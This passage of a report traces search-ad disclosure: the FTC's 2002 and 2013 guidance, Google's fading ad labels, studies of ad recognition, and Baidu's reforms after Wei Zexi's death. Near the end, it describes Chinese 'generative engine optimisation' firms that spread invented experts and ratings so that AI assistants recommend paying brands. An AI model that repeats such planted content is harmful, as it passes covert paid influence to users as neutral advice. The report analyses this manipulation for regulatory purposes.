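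AltaVista's programme raised more direct doubts about whether payment affected ranking. A spokeswoman said that the crawler might visit paying sites more often but that payment did not guarantee a higher place. Sinclair cites a November 2002 report by Sullivan that one type of paid listing might nevertheless get a boost in some circumstances. Such a boost would be harder for users to notice than a vague heading on AltaVista's page, because they could not see why one site ranked above another. The same problem would arise if Larkfield paid for a place among the documents that an assistant's software fetches.

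Google rejected paid inclusion for years and then adopted it. In a 2012 Search Engine Land article, *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, Sullivan complained that Google had supplied its own definition of paid inclusion. Google said the term had historically meant paid results that looked no different from unpaid ones, which would exclude its labeled shopping listings. The FTC staff defined paid inclusion by what the payment bought, regardless of the label.

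In their 2013 guidance update, the staff wrote that including or ranking a result even partly because of payment "is a form of advertising". That seemed to remove much of the distinction between paid inclusion and paid placement. But Mary Engle, then head of the FTC's advertising division, said in Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”* that a company would not necessarily have to mark every listing. Consumers had to be able to tell that all the results were there because of payment, she said, and "a little tiny word 'ad'" would not be enough.

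### The recommendations

The 2002 letter ended with three recommendations for all search companies:

1. Distinguish paid-ranking results from unpaid results with clear and conspicuous disclosures.
2. Clearly and conspicuously explain and disclose any use of paid inclusion.
3. Make no statement that might mislead consumers about how the engine generates its results.

The third recommendation is the easiest to apply to an assistant. A promise that advertising does not influence an assistant's answers is a claim about how the company produces them, and it can be false even if there is no item on the screen to label.

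The staff also encouraged companies that supplied results to other websites, as Overture did, to discuss with those sites whether the paid results met the same standards. This was sensible, since advertisers paid the supplier while the other site chose the heading. But a supplier could follow this recommendation without persuading the site to change anything. The recommendations also covered metasearch engines, which send a query to several other engines and combine the results.

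Hippsley's letter did not address companies that promoted their own material. Yahoo, for instance, usually placed "Inside Yahoo" matches at the top of its results. Thomas and Forbes told Sullivan that it was safer to disclose any favouritism, but the written recommendations were about payment.

### Compliance without an order

Some companies had changed their labels before the letter arrived. ClickZ's *FTC Warns Sites on Paid Listings* reported that AOL had replaced "Partner Search Results" on Netscape with "Sponsored Links". Lycos had adopted "Sponsored Search Listings" after the complaint and focus groups of its own. Stoever had said that such labels would hurt users, but a year later Wilde called them "a better user experience overall". AltaVista insisted in Orr's *Internet search engines mull change in ad practices* that its disclosure was not misleading, but by January 2003 it was using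 the heading "Sponsored Matches". Public pressure, backed by some possibility of legal action, seems to have worked reasonably well in getting companies to change their headings.

The letter worked less well on paid inclusion. Wilde was pleased that the FTC had issued suggestions rather than a mandate. Wilde said Lycos had no plans to label sites that had paid for inclusion, and the letter carried no penalty for leaving them unlabeled.

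Sinclair argued that the FTC should bring a case against at least one search company. In its order against National Media, the infomercial company, the FTC had prescribed the exact wording of the disclosure, which other advertisers could follow. The search letter let each company decide what was clear enough. AltaVista, for example, put a new heading above its paid listings but showed them in the same font, colour and spacing as the unpaid ones. Sinclair wanted every site to label paid placement with the same standard phrase, set it apart by position and colour, and add another visual difference of the company's choice.

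Those rules would have been easier to enforce. The FTC would have to prove deception in a new case, as Engle acknowledged in 2013, whereas under an order it would only have to check whether the company had used the required words. But Thomas thought specific rules would leave companies too little leeway, and Sinclair's requirements illustrate the problem, because rules about colour and spacing suit a list of links but are little help with a paragraph in which payment has changed the advice. The staff's general principle, that users should know when payment has affected a ranking, is easier to extend to an assistant but harder to enforce.

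Search companies also complained that people ignored disclosures. MSN had once put an "About" link beside "Featured Sites" but removed it because so few people clicked. Forbes replied that companies should research how to reach their users. Sullivan compared the labels to ingredient lists on food, which not everyone reads but matter a great deal to those who do. His comparison is a fair defence of providing the information, though labels don't help people who never notice them.

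Public awareness hardly changed after the letter. Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Users* (2005) reported that 62% of searchers did not know that engines carried both paid and unpaid results, close to the figure from the survey the FTC staff had used. About one in six said they could always tell the two apart. About 70% approved of some paid results if they kept search free, but 45% said they would stop using an engine that did not make clear which results were paid.

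ClickZ's *Search Engine Disclosure Ratings* (2003) checked 11 search engines against the FTC's guidance almost a year after the letter. Only Netscape failed on paid placement, because it left some boxes at the side of the page unlabeled. Eight engines used paid inclusion, and four of those did not disclose it adequately. One of the four was AlltheWeb, which had consulted the FTC in 2002 about a link labeled "what's included" beside the heading of its results. The FTC had liked the wording because it might make people curious enough to click. The link, by then renamed "About", disappeared when AlltheWeb redesigned its page in March 2003.

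## The weakening of search ad labels and the FTC's 2013 letter

Google's boxes marked "Sponsored Link" were among the labels that the FTC's attorneys personally liked in 2002. Google kept a coloured background behind the ads above its results for about 12 years, changing the colour several times, and then removed it. These were the main steps, most of which appear in Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results*:

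| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| By 2004 | Ads at the side of the page lose their coloured background |
| April 2007 | The background of ads above the results goes from blue to yellow |
| 2010 | Violet replaces yellow, and in November "Ads" replaces "Sponsored links" |
| 2011 | Yellow returns |
| 2013 | A paler yellow |
| Late 2013 to 2014 | White background, with a small yellow "Ad" label beside each ad |
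| 2016 | The "Ad" label turns green |
| 2017 | Green letters on white, inside a thin green outline |
| May 2019 | Plain black "Ad" with no outline, on phones |
| January 2020 | The same design on desktop computers, which Google quickly starts to revise |
| 2022 | Bold black "Sponsored" on its own line |
| 2025 | One larger "Sponsored results" heading over each group of text ads |

The 2007 change partly benefited users. According to Google (2007), clicking anywhere in the blue box had previously taken people to the advertiser's site. In the yellow box, only the ad's top line was a link, which Google expected to reduce accidental clicks.

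The later changes are harder to defend on those grounds. When the label turned green, a Google spokesperson quoted in MarTech's *Green is in, yellow is out in Google text ad labels* cited "positive feedback from users and advertisers". Sundeep Jain, who oversaw Google's text ads, told a conference that the company wanted fewer colours on the page. But paid and unpaid listings both showed their web addresses in green, so the label's colour no longer set an ad apart.

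The 2019 design went further by putting a small site logo at the top of each unpaid result, where paid results had the word "Ad". Google said that more than two-thirds of the people who tested the mobile version found the results quicker to scan, but that doesn't show whether they could pick out the ads. Phone users had the design for eight months without much protest, but desktop users objected as soon as they got it. *More On The Ad Bubble* (DSHR's Blog, 2020) quotes a New York Times account in which users accused Google of trying to trick them and marketing executives complained that the blurring forced them to spend more.

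Benjamin Edelman, one of the economists who had studied GoTo's auctions, tried to measure the fading in *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014* (Edelman, 2014). He took colours from old screenshots and placed them on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The background of the ads above the results scored 0.934 in 2004, 0.960 in 2013 and 1 in 2014. Edelman consults for companies that compete with Google, though anyone with the screenshots could repeat the measurement. The scale is a little crude because it records only brightness, so a pale grey and a pale yellow can score the same even if people notice the yellow more easily, but the final change to plain white would be clear on any scale.

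The yellow "Ad" label that replaced coloured backgrounds measured 40 by 15 pixels when users first saw it in November 2013, and 22 by 15 by the following summer. The smaller label covered 330 square pixels, while the old backgrounds had regularly covered thousands or tens of thousands.

When Google changed its ad label from "Sponsored links" to "Ads" in 2010, the design changed more than the wording. "Ads" is a plainer word, but the new label covered about a quarter of the area of the old one and could nearly fit inside an "o" of the company's logo. Google gave no public reason for the change. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label* reports that Google later returned to the word "Sponsored".

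In September 2024 Google tested a design much closer to the old boxes, with a tall grey background behind the ads, the words "Promoted results" above them and "All results" above the unpaid listings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests New Ad Label / Design That Makes Ads Stand Out* (2024) described the ads as far more noticeable. The design Google adopted in 2025 relies on the heading "Sponsored results". Google says that the heading stays on the screen as people scroll, that each group contains no more than four text ads, and that users can collapse the group with a button. The heading can also appear directly above or below an AI Overview, the generated summary shown with some searches. Google's announcement does not mention any shading or border. The 2025 label is probably the most prominent for a decade, which shows that the trend toward weaker labels can reverse without an order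 from a regulator.

### Why a fainter label pays

Google charges advertisers per click, so a design that produces more ad clicks brings in more money, whether people wanted the ad or mistook it for an unpaid result. Web companies often choose designs with A/B tests, showing different versions of a page to different users and keeping the one that performs better. Edelman pointed out that if the company counts ad clicks as success, the test will favour a fainter label.

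Suppose a clear label gets 40 ad clicks per thousand searches and a faint one gets 44. At $2 a click, the faint label earns $8 more per thousand searches, but the test does not record that the four extra people thought they were opening an unpaid result. A series of these tests could make a label fainter and fainter without anyone at the company intending to deceive. An assistant's operator could run the same kind of test on the wording of an answer, and a version that mentioned Larkfield, the invented insurer, a little earlier might be chosen because it earned more.

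Google does not share data on how labels affect clicks, as Search Engine Land's *Goodbye green?* noted, so the outside evidence comes from advertisers. Gene McKenna, a product director at the discount company Groupon, compared clicks before and after Google removed the coloured background. Before the change, Groupon's unpaid listings got about 15% more clicks than its ads. At one point afterwards, its ads got 75% more clicks than its unpaid listings. Edelman describes this as roughly double the paid clicks. The ratio of paid to unpaid clicks did double, but if Groupon's total clicks stayed the same, its paid clicks rose by a little over a third.

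Many of these people had been looking for Groupon anyway, so Groupon was now paying for visitors who would otherwise have come for free. McKenna found that after three months, most users had nearly gone back to skipping the ads. Edelman replied that Google changes its page often, and that a few months of confusion after each change adds up.

In another before-and-after comparison, the search marketing firm The Search Agency found that its clients' ads had an 11.4% higher click-through rate after Google changed the label from "Sponsored Links" to "Ads", according to Search Engine Land's *Study: Change From “Sponsored Links” To “Ads” Increased CTRs On Google*. Neither comparison had a control group, and The Search Agency's covered a few days in November, when more people are shopping. Both results are consistent with the incentive Edelman described, but they can't establish how large it is.

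A clear label might also raise a search engine's revenue in the long run. If people know which listings are ads, those who click on them may be more likely to buy, and advertisers might then bid more per click. A short test of two page designs would miss any such effect, because advertisers need time to change their bids.

### Sullivan's request for a review

In June 2012 Danny Sullivan, by then editor in chief of Search Engine Land, wrote to the FTC that it seemed to be failing to enforce its own guidelines. Sullivan, who had covered search since 1996, asked the agency to review how well search companies were complying and to consider whether the guidelines needed updating.

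Sullivan was fairly satisfied with the labels on paid placement, but he found that the shading behind ads could be hard to see, depending on the screen. The shading on Google, Bing and Yahoo was hard to see on his 2010 laptop but very distinct on his 2011 one, and Ask's was hard to see on both. A company that checked its design on a good screen could therefore miss how it looked to many users.

His main complaint was about paid inclusion. A search for "dvd players" on Bing brought up a box of shopping results with no notice that some sellers might have paid to appear. Bing's help page for shoppers did not mention payment either, although its page for merchants promised that "paid offers will be highlighted". On the travel site TripAdvisor, hotels could use "Special Offers" to appear at the top of their area's list regardless of their ranking. Search Engine Land, which published the letter,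 had also looked at the shopping site Nextag, which did not seem to disclose paid inclusion even though its chief executive had just accused Google in the Wall Street Journal of hiding paid placement.

Sullivan also raised two matters that the 2002 recommendations had left out: what search engines should do when they promote their own content, and whether phone makers and browser companies should disclose that a search company had paid to be the default. A trade group for search marketers and a travel industry group also wrote to the FTC.

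### What the FTC staff asked for in 2013

The FTC staff answered in June 2013 with a new letter to AOL, Ask.com, Bing, Blekko, DuckDuckGo, Google and Yahoo, and to 17 busy shopping, travel and local search sites, which the agency would not name.

The FTC staff wrote that search companies had embraced the 2002 guidance at first, but that the staff had since "observed a decline in compliance". They pointed to background shading that many people might be unable to detect on their computers or phones. They also cited a 2012 survey by SEO Book, a search marketing site, in which people failed to recognise ads on a results page about half the time.

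The FTC staff's advice was more specific than in 2002. The staff recommended setting ads apart with prominent shading that has a clear outline, a prominent border, or both. Each search engine should also use a text label that says unambiguously that the item is an ad, in type large enough to notice. The label should be immediately in front of the ad or in the upper left-hand corner of the block of ads. The FTC told Sullivan that "in front" meant above. A company should use the same term everywhere it labels ads.

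For results that a device reads aloud, the staff asked for an audio disclosure loud enough and slow enough for ordinary listeners to hear and understand. A spoken answer has no shading, border or upper left-hand corner to mark an ad, so the disclosure has to be spoken at the right moment. If a voice assistant read out three insurers and Larkfield had paid to be first, the assistant could say so before naming Larkfield. This part of the letter comes closest to the problem of a generated answer, although it still assumes that someone can identify the paid item.

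The staff also tried to cover future products. The FTC announced that the guidance applied "regardless of the precise form that search takes now or in the future", and it mentioned social media, phone apps and voice assistants. In the letter, the staff gave the example of a social network that recommends restaurants a user's friends have enjoyed. If payment even partly influenced which restaurants appear or which come first, the network should clearly mark those recommendations as advertising.

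The cover letter to the specialised sites was broader still. Engle (2013) asked them to distinguish advertising from natural results "or otherwise make clear" if payment had played a part in the results. An assistant that gave a sponsored answer in one piece could not separate the advertising, but it could tell the user that an insurer had paid to influence the answer. The 2013 guidance is hard to read as exempting assistants that people use to search.

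### After the letter

About five months later, Google began testing ads with no background colour. Charles Arthur, a Guardian journalist, told Edelman that Google read the guidance as a choice between visual cues and text labels. Edelman replied that the FTC staff had said a search engine should have a text label "in addition to the visual cues", and had praised companies for combining the two.

Edelman's reading of the recommendations seems better. But the FTC staff also wrote that a company could use any method that consumers would notice and understand. Google could therefore argue that it had departed from the recommendations without breaking the law, and an outsider would need evidence of what users understood to refute that.

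Like Google, Yahoo chose less noticeable designs. Search Engine Land's *Ad Demarcations In Search Engine Results Have Become More Muted* found that Yahoo marked the end of its main block of ads with a thin line and did not label the ads individually. On phones, Yahoo's disclosures were nearly invisible, while Bing still put a light green background behind its ads.

The guidance still appears to stand, as the FTC's announcement was on its website in March 2026 with no notice of withdrawal. But the FTC seems never to have brought a case against a search company over faint labels. Its staff had said they would keep monitoring the specialised sites, and Engle had acknowledged that they would have to prove deception in any case they brought. Search companies moved away from the letter's advice soon after receiving it and do not appear to have suffered for it.

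### What people say about labels

Proving deception would depend partly on research into what labels do, and the main studies don't agree.

For its 2005 survey, the Pew Research Center interviewed 2,200 American adults by telephone in May and June 2004, of whom 1,399 used the internet. It found that 62% of searchers did not know about paid results. Of those who did know, 47% said they could always tell which results were paid, and 45% said they could not. The interviewers did not show anyone a results page, so these answers reflect people's confidence, which may not match their ability.

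People who knew about paid results tended to trust search engines less. Among those who did not consider search engines a fair and unbiased source, 55% had heard of paid results, compared with 33% of those who did. Sceptical people may read more about search engines, so this does not prove that learning about payment reduces trust. When asked how companies could best mark paid results, 42% chose a label with the word "paid" or "sponsored", 20% a different size or colour, 19% a separate section and 12% a written explanation.

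### An experiment with "Paid Advertisement"

Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, tested the wording of ad labels on real search engines. They recruited participants through an online survey company and asked them to find three websites that sold a certain inflatable mattress, then three treatments for leukaemia. Participants searched through a browser window supplied by the researchers, who altered the labels without telling them. One group saw "Sponsored links" or similar, one saw "Ads", and one saw "Paid Advertisement", the wording that the FTC had required in infomercials.

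Edelman and Gilchrist reported that people who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". Nearly all the effect came from the mattress task, since people clicked few ads when reading about leukaemia. The drop was largest among people without a college degree and people who didn't use the internet much. The number of ads clicked did not differ significantly between "Ads" and "Sponsored links".

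The researchers asked participants afterwards how many ads they had clicked, because a fall in clicks might mean only that the label had put people off ads they would have found useful. Those who saw "Paid Advertisement" answered more accurately, which suggests that they better understood what they were clicking.

The percentages are less certain than they look. They are adjusted for age, education, income and other traits. Before adjustment, the "Sponsored links" group clicked an average of 2.31 ads per person, the "Ads" group 1.99 and the "Paid Advertisement" group 1.90. The "Paid Advertisement" group therefore clicked 18% fewer ads than the "Sponsored links" group, but only 4% fewer than the "Ads" group. Adjustment raised that 4% to 27%, although it usually makes little difference when a computer has assigned people to groups at random.

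The exclusions are another problem. The researchers analysed 449 of the 723 people who finished. They dropped the heaviest clickers, who included 13 people from the "Paid Advertisement" group and only three from the "Sponsored links" group, which alone would tend to lower the first group's average. The experiment gives some evidence that plainer words reduce ad clicks, but the true effect could be well below a quarter.

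### A much larger experiment with restaurants

Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, had far more people to work with. They ran their experiment for about six weeks in 2014 on the Android app of Zomato, a restaurant search company, with 265,975 users in large cities in South Asia and the Middle East. The app had not carried ads before. Zomato assigned each user at random to one of six versions:

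- no ads
- ads with no label
- ads with the label "Ad"
- ads with the label "Sponsored"
- ads with the label "Ad" and a coloured highlight
- ads with the label "Sponsored" and a coloured highlight

The ads looked like ordinary restaurant listings, and each user's unpaid results stayed the same and in the same order in every version.

The design tests for deception. If an ordinary label fails, users should behave as though there were no label, whereas if it works, they should behave as they do when a highlight makes the ad hard to miss. The researchers recorded whether users opened the advertised restaurant's page and then tapped the button to call it.

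Users who saw the ads were 41% more likely to open the restaurant's page than users who saw none, and roughly two-thirds more likely to call. Labelling the ads did not hurt the advertisers. Users called in about 3 of every 10,000 cases when the ad was unlabelled, the same rate as with no ad, and in 5 to 7 of every 10,000 when it was labelled. There was no statistically detectable difference in behaviour between ordinary and highlighted labels, or between labels that read "Ad" and "Sponsored".

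Most of the extra calls came from people who saw the ad, kept looking and later opened the same restaurant's page through its unpaid listing. About 85% of people who reached the page by clicking the ad went on to look at other restaurants, compared with 73% of those who came through the unpaid listing. Sahni and Nair concluded that the ads did not trick users, who took the advertising as information about the restaurant. The published version, *Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (Sahni and Nair, 2020), keeps that conclusion.

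Their evidence is strong for page visits and weaker for calls. The margins of error in the 2016 draft suggest that the highlight reduced visits by at most about 4%. Calls were very rare, and the result for them was compatible with anything from a fall of about 44% to a rise of 13%, so the experiment could have missed quite a large effect on the calls that mattered most to the restaurants.

### Why the results differ

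The studies disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Pew asked people what they knew, but someone can be unaware of paid ranking and still understand the word "Ad" when they see it. Edelman and Gilchrist counted clicks. Sahni and Nair tracked what people did after they clicked, and many went on to compare other restaurants, so a mistaken click may have done little harm. Under the FTC's test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people about something that matters to their choice. None of the three studies measures both parts of that test.

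The studies also changed the labels in different ways. Edelman and Gilchrist changed only the wording, while Sahni and Nair added a coloured highlight, which identifies a listing as an ad but also draws attention to it. Some users may have avoided the highlighted ads while others noticed them for the first time, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Zomato's users never saw the label "Paid Advertisement", so the experiment does not show that those words would have had no effect.

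The people and products differed too. Half of Edelman and Gilchrist's participants were older than 47, and the effect was largest among the less educated. Zomato's users tended to be highly educated and between 25 and 34. An ad for a nearby restaurant is often useful to someone looking for dinner, and a restaurant that can afford to advertise may seem like a safer choice. Sahni and Nair warned against applying their result to settings where ads are annoying, irrelevant or poorly disclosed.

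The reassuring result also depended on ads appearing in a list with unpaid results. Users could scroll past an ad for a restaurant and find the same restaurant among the unpaid results, next to its competitors. A traveller who asks an assistant about insurance may get only one answer, with no unpaid answer to compare it with.

### Recognition in 2025

The *Adults Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that 51% of search engine users could identify sponsored links in search results. DIGIT reports that Ofcom showed people a Google search and asked about the results at the top, so this tested recognition, unlike Pew's survey. People over 65 did best, at 59%, and those aged 16 to 24 did worst, at 37%, so growing up with search engines evidently does not teach people to spot the ads.

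About half of users in Ofcom's survey could not identify ads that had a label and their own place on the page. This 2025 figure is close to the one FTC staff cited 12 years earlier, although the two surveys used different questions and different people. According to DIGIT, British adults' ability to recognise online advertising has shown no long-term improvement. Ofcom carried out its survey before Google introduced the "Sponsored results" heading, so later surveys may show whether a larger label helps.

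## Baidu's paid listings after the death of Wei Zexi

In 2016, after the death of Wei Zexi, a student with cancer whose family had found his treatment through Baidu, Chinese regulators ordered the company to change its paid listings. Baidu, the country's largest search company, had to label them more clearly, show fewer of them and stop ranking them by price alone. A limit on the number of paid listings can help even people who don't recognise an ad.

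### How Baidu sold and marked its listings

Baidu had more than 80% of the Chinese search market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu chief says Chinese online search giant must change culture*. AFP's *Chinese search giant's model 'misleading'* (2016) reported that search brought in nearly 84% of Baidu's revenue in 2015, mostly from customers who paid by the click for what its annual report called "priority placement". Analysts quoted by Fortune (2016) thought about a quarter of Baidu's revenue came from medical and health-care advertisers.

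Xinhua's *Baidu's objectivity compromised by profit model* (2016) reported that the more an advertiser paid, the higher its link appeared. But in a statement to investors, Baidu (2016) said regulators had found that bids had "significant weight", which suggests that other factors also affected the ranking.

Baidu labeled each paid result *tuiguang*. Marbridge Consulting's *Baidu Changes Designation on Paid Search Results to 'Commercial Promotion'* (2016) translates the word as promotion, marketing or recommendation. A reader could therefore think Baidu was vouching for the site. American search companies had caused the same confusion with headings such as "Recommended Sites".

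Chinese paid search had drawn complaints before Wei's death. In *Chinese-Language Search* (Liu, 2008), Google's Liu Jun criticised business models that let a poor site buy its way into the results for a little money, though Google was a competitor. In 2011 Baidu apologised after state television reported fraudulent ads for airline tickets and unlicensed medicines. Early in 2016 it was criticised for selling control of an online haemophilia forum to an unlicensed private hospital. According to state media, the hospital promoted itself there and deleted comments that questioned its credentials.

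### What happened to Wei Zexi

Wei was a 21-year-old computer science student at Xidian University. In 2014 doctors diagnosed him with synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer. His family searched on Baidu and found an immunotherapy treatment at a Beijing hospital run by the armed police. They paid 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), the treatment failed, and Wei died on April 12, 2016. Two months earlier he had written on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that Baidu was partly to blame.

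Investigators found that the hospital had broken the rules on outsourcing departments and made false claims in medical advertisements, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu ordered to change how it operates by China's internet watchdog*. A private company, Shanghai Claison Bio-tech, provided the treatment, which doctors described as still experimental. The hospital dismissed two senior executives, and the authorities handed two civilians over to the police.

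The public accounts establish that the listing led the family to the hospital, but not that Wei would have lived longer without it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, concluded that Baidu's results had influenced his choice of treatment. Baidu left that conclusion out of its English summary of the findings. The South China Morning Post later reported that Wei had lost critical time in which to find a cure, but AFP reported that his disease was already terminal when his relatives searched.

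It is also unclear whether a better label would have changed the family's decision. They were choosing a state hospital, and its status may have reassured them more than its position on the page. What's on Weibo reported that some users of the social network Weibo thought Baidu was taking the blame for the government's failures. Analysts in the Independent Chinese PEN Center's *China Curbs Baidu Amid Growing Calls For Better Healthcare Regulation* also saw the case as a symptom of weak health-care regulation. They have a point, since the hospital made the false medical claims, but Baidu had taken money to show those claims to patients.

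### The orders to Baidu

The Cyberspace Administration, the advertising regulator and the health ministry sent investigators to Baidu on May 2 and announced their findings a week later. They told Baidu to:

- mark paid results clearly and warn users of the risks
- keep paid results below 30% of each page
- make advertisers' credibility and reputation major factors in the ranking by May 31
- refuse medical advertisers that lacked official qualifications
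- handle complaints, remove unlawful listings at once and compensate users whom misleading ads had harmed

Accounts differ on what the regulator ordered Baidu to change about its rankings. Zhang (2016), a Caixin reporter, quoted the regulator as saying that Baidu could not rank results "merely based on the amount of money" customers paid. Xinhua reported a stronger demand, that Baidu give the most weight to an objective assessment of the advertiser, and said Baidu had agreed to make bids secondary.

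Baidu also promised one billion yuan (about $150 million) for users who could prove that fraudulent marketing had harmed them. It said it had removed 126 million items from 2,518 medical institutions during the investigation.

### Limits on number, rank and access

The 30% cap was supposed to guarantee that most of the page was unpaid, whether or not anyone read the labels. Before the deadline, Marbridge noticed that Baidu could meet the cap by adding unpaid results below the ads. On May 19, a desktop search for "wealth management" returned 18 main results, and the first eight (44%) were ads. Adding nine unpaid results at the bottom would have reduced that share to just under 30%, but users would still have seen eight ads first. The page also had eight ads at the side, and counting those would have made the cap much harder to meet. A percentage limit therefore needs a rule about which items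 count and where the paid ones may go.

The order on ranking dealt directly with the position of listings. Suppose a private clinic bids 30 yuan a click and a public hospital bids 10. Under an invented formula that multiplies the bid by a credibility score, the clinic scores 30 × 0.2 = 6 and the hospital 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the hospital comes first. Google's relevance weighting could instead favor the clinic if its promise of a cure attracted more clicks. But a credibility score requires someone to decide what credibility means, and users can't easily check the scores. The hospital that treated Wei might have scored well because it belonged to the armed police.

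Checks on advertisers keep some listings off the page. In Wei's case, checking the hospital's licence would not have been enough, because the hospital was genuine and the problem was an outsourced treatment and false claims about it. Baidu partly addressed this by agreeing, at the military's request, to stop all promotion in the name of the army and the armed police.

Compensation comes too late for someone in Wei's position, but it makes misleading ads more expensive for the search company, which otherwise earns the same from a click on a bad clinic's ad as from a click on a good one's. The added expense depends on how many users can prove their losses, and a patient who was already seriously ill would find it difficult to prove that an ad had made things worse.

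### Paid search becomes advertising

The orders of May 9 applied only to Baidu, but the Cyberspace Administration extended several of them to all search services in its *Internet Information Search Services Management Regulations* (2016), which took effect on August 1. Search companies had to check their customers' qualifications, set a limit on the share of paid results on a page, separate paid results from unpaid ones and label each paid result. The regulations gave no figure for the limit, so other companies apparently did not have to adopt Baidu's 30% limit.

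The regulator also banned search companies from blocking negative content about advertisers (China Daily, *China releases search engine regulation following Baidu scandal*, 2016). Unlike a label, the ban works against paid omission. It would apply if Larkfield, the invented insurer, paid a search company to hide complaints about its refusal to cover skiing accidents.

A second set of rules settled that paid search was advertising. China had amended its Advertising Law in 2015 to cover the internet for the first time (Zhu and Cai, 2016, *China Tightens Regulations on Online Advertisements*). The advertising regulator's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Internet Advertising* (2016), in force from September 1, then listed paid search ads as a kind of internet advertising. The measures required every paid search ad to carry the word "advertisement" prominently and to be clearly distinct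 from the unpaid results. Baidu had changed its label in May to "commercial promotion", which was plainer than the previous label but not the word the measures required.

Advertising law also imposed duties unrelated to the page's appearance. Advertisers were responsible for the truth of their ads. Companies that published ads had to verify each advertiser's identity and documents, compare the documents with the ad's content, and refuse ads that did not match. Nobody could publish a medical ad until the authorities had reviewed it. This last rule most directly addresses the fault in Wei's case, because a reviewer could have questioned the claims about the treatment.

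The measures allowed investigators to copy contracts, accounts and back-end advertising data. An official can tell from the screen whether a result is labelled, but not whether payment moved it from fifth place to second. An assistant's answer would present the same problem, and the contract might be the only clear evidence that payment had changed the wording.

A Chinese official could penalise a company because an ad was not identifiable as an ad, whereas the FTC in the United States would have to prove that a faint label was likely to deceive people. Broader measures replaced the interim ones in May 2023 and cover commercial advertising in text, images, audio, video or other forms on websites and apps, whether it promotes a product directly or indirectly (*Measures for the Administration of Internet Advertising*, 2023). They seem broad enough to include advertising in an AI assistant.

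### Revenue and compliance

On June 13, 2016, Baidu cut its second-quarter revenue forecast by about a tenth, from between 20.1 and 20.6 billion yuan to between 18.1 and 18.2 billion (Baidu, 2016). Baidu said the main reasons were that many medical customers had reduced or delayed their spending while regulators reviewed them, and that it was showing fewer paid links. Second-quarter profit fell by 34%, the steepest drop since Baidu went public, although revenue still rose by 10.2% (Fortune, 2016).

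The effect lasted through the year. In the fourth quarter Baidu had 452,000 active advertisers, down 18.6% from a year earlier, and its adjusted advertising revenue was down 6.4%. Revenue per advertiser rose 14.2%, perhaps because Baidu lost mainly small customers or because those who stayed paid more for fewer ad slots. We can't tell which from the totals. In its annual report, Baidu acknowledged that the measures had reduced customers and revenue in the short term.

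*Quantity Caps, Paid-Position Auctions and Search Engine Ranking* (Li, 2022) later studied paid positions under the cap, using data on consumers' product searches. The search engine's ordering improved the match between shoppers and sellers in every paid position except the last, but it raised the engine's profit only in the first. Li attributed this difference mainly to the minimum bid, which was not set at the most profitable level. The result suggests that the interests of shoppers and the search company can differ even when paid listings are capped. The study does not show what the cap itself changed, and it concerns shopping rather than medicine.

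Evidence on compliance is mixed. Baidu said in June 2016 that it had reduced the number of paid links, refused some customers and given credibility more weight, but these are its own statements. Later that year the Cyberspace Administration's Beijing branch investigated it again, after online betting operators opened advertising accounts in the names of legitimate companies. The betting links appeared at night and vanished during the day. The investigators blamed poor monitoring of advertisers.

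Health advertising also remained a problem. Baidu removed 1.1 billion rule-breaking ads in the first five months of 2019, according to Caixin's *Baidu Removes 1.1 Billion Problematic Ads as Regulators Clamp Down* (2019). That figure could reflect stricter enforcement, more bad ads, or both. One of the most frequent violations was using keywords that closely resembled more common ones, particularly in health care.

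### Bought recommendations in AI answers

On March 15, 2026, China's annual consumer rights programme on state television exposed a trade in manipulating AI answers. The businesses sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means producing and placing material so that assistants will find it and mention a client. *What Is Generative Engine Optimisation?* (Song and Wang, 2026) reported that a brand might get into an answer for 2,000 yuan. The less scrupulous firms spread cheap articles with invented experts, reports and rankings across small websites and social media accounts.

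One assistant recommended a smart wristband that did not exist. Lian Yunbo, a researcher at a government-backed institute, explained in Beijing Youth Daily's *The Information Contest Behind an AI Recommendation* (2026) that a model is more likely to present a claim as a consensus if the claim appears often, is neatly formatted and seems to have many sources. GEO firms test their work by asking the assistant the same questions before and after, and consider the job done once the brand appears with the desired description. The newspaper found that the trade had continued after the broadcast made more people aware of it.

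Companies in this trade pay an intermediary to alter what the assistant reads, and the assistant's operator may not know about it. Larkfield could pay for a more favourable answer this way even from an assistant that accepted no advertising. The operator's promise of answer independence would be true, but the traveller would still get advice that Larkfield had paid to influence.

Local regulators have started to issue fines. In October 2026, IT Home's *Shenzhen GEO Firm Fined 50,000 Yuan* (2026) reported that Shenzhen's market regulator had fined a small firm that tested models to learn what they tended to cite, then posted invented industry ratings on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false publicity under unfair-competition law. In June, the regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district had fined another firm the same amount for publishing invented figures about itself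 on its own website, including a score of 99.6 and a market share of 49%. The Chaoyang regulator considered that the firm had disrupted the normal operation of AI search products.

That last finding may be hard to extend to other cases. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *Drawing the Line Between GEO "Optimisation" and "Poisoning"* (2026) that an assistant's use of false information does not necessarily mean anyone has disrupted the assistant in the legal sense. False publicity is easier to prove, because a regulator can act on an invented rating without showing that an assistant repeated it or that a customer believed it. Chen and Zhu recommend proving an effect on the answers with repeated tests over time, because the same question can produce different answers, and with records of what the firm published and where.

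China has not banned GEO itself. Xinhuanet, the state news agency's website, sells a service to help brands appear in AI answers, and *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes voluntary industry standards on contracts, pricing and manipulation. Chen and Zhu think that publishing true, verifiable information so that an assistant will pick it up is ordinary competition. They find it much harder to classify a campaign in which no single statement is plainly false, but a firm selects favourable facts and repeats them across many sites until the assistant recommends its client. Both fines were for invented figures, so they do not settle how to treat such a campaign.

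## European rules against undisclosed paid ranking

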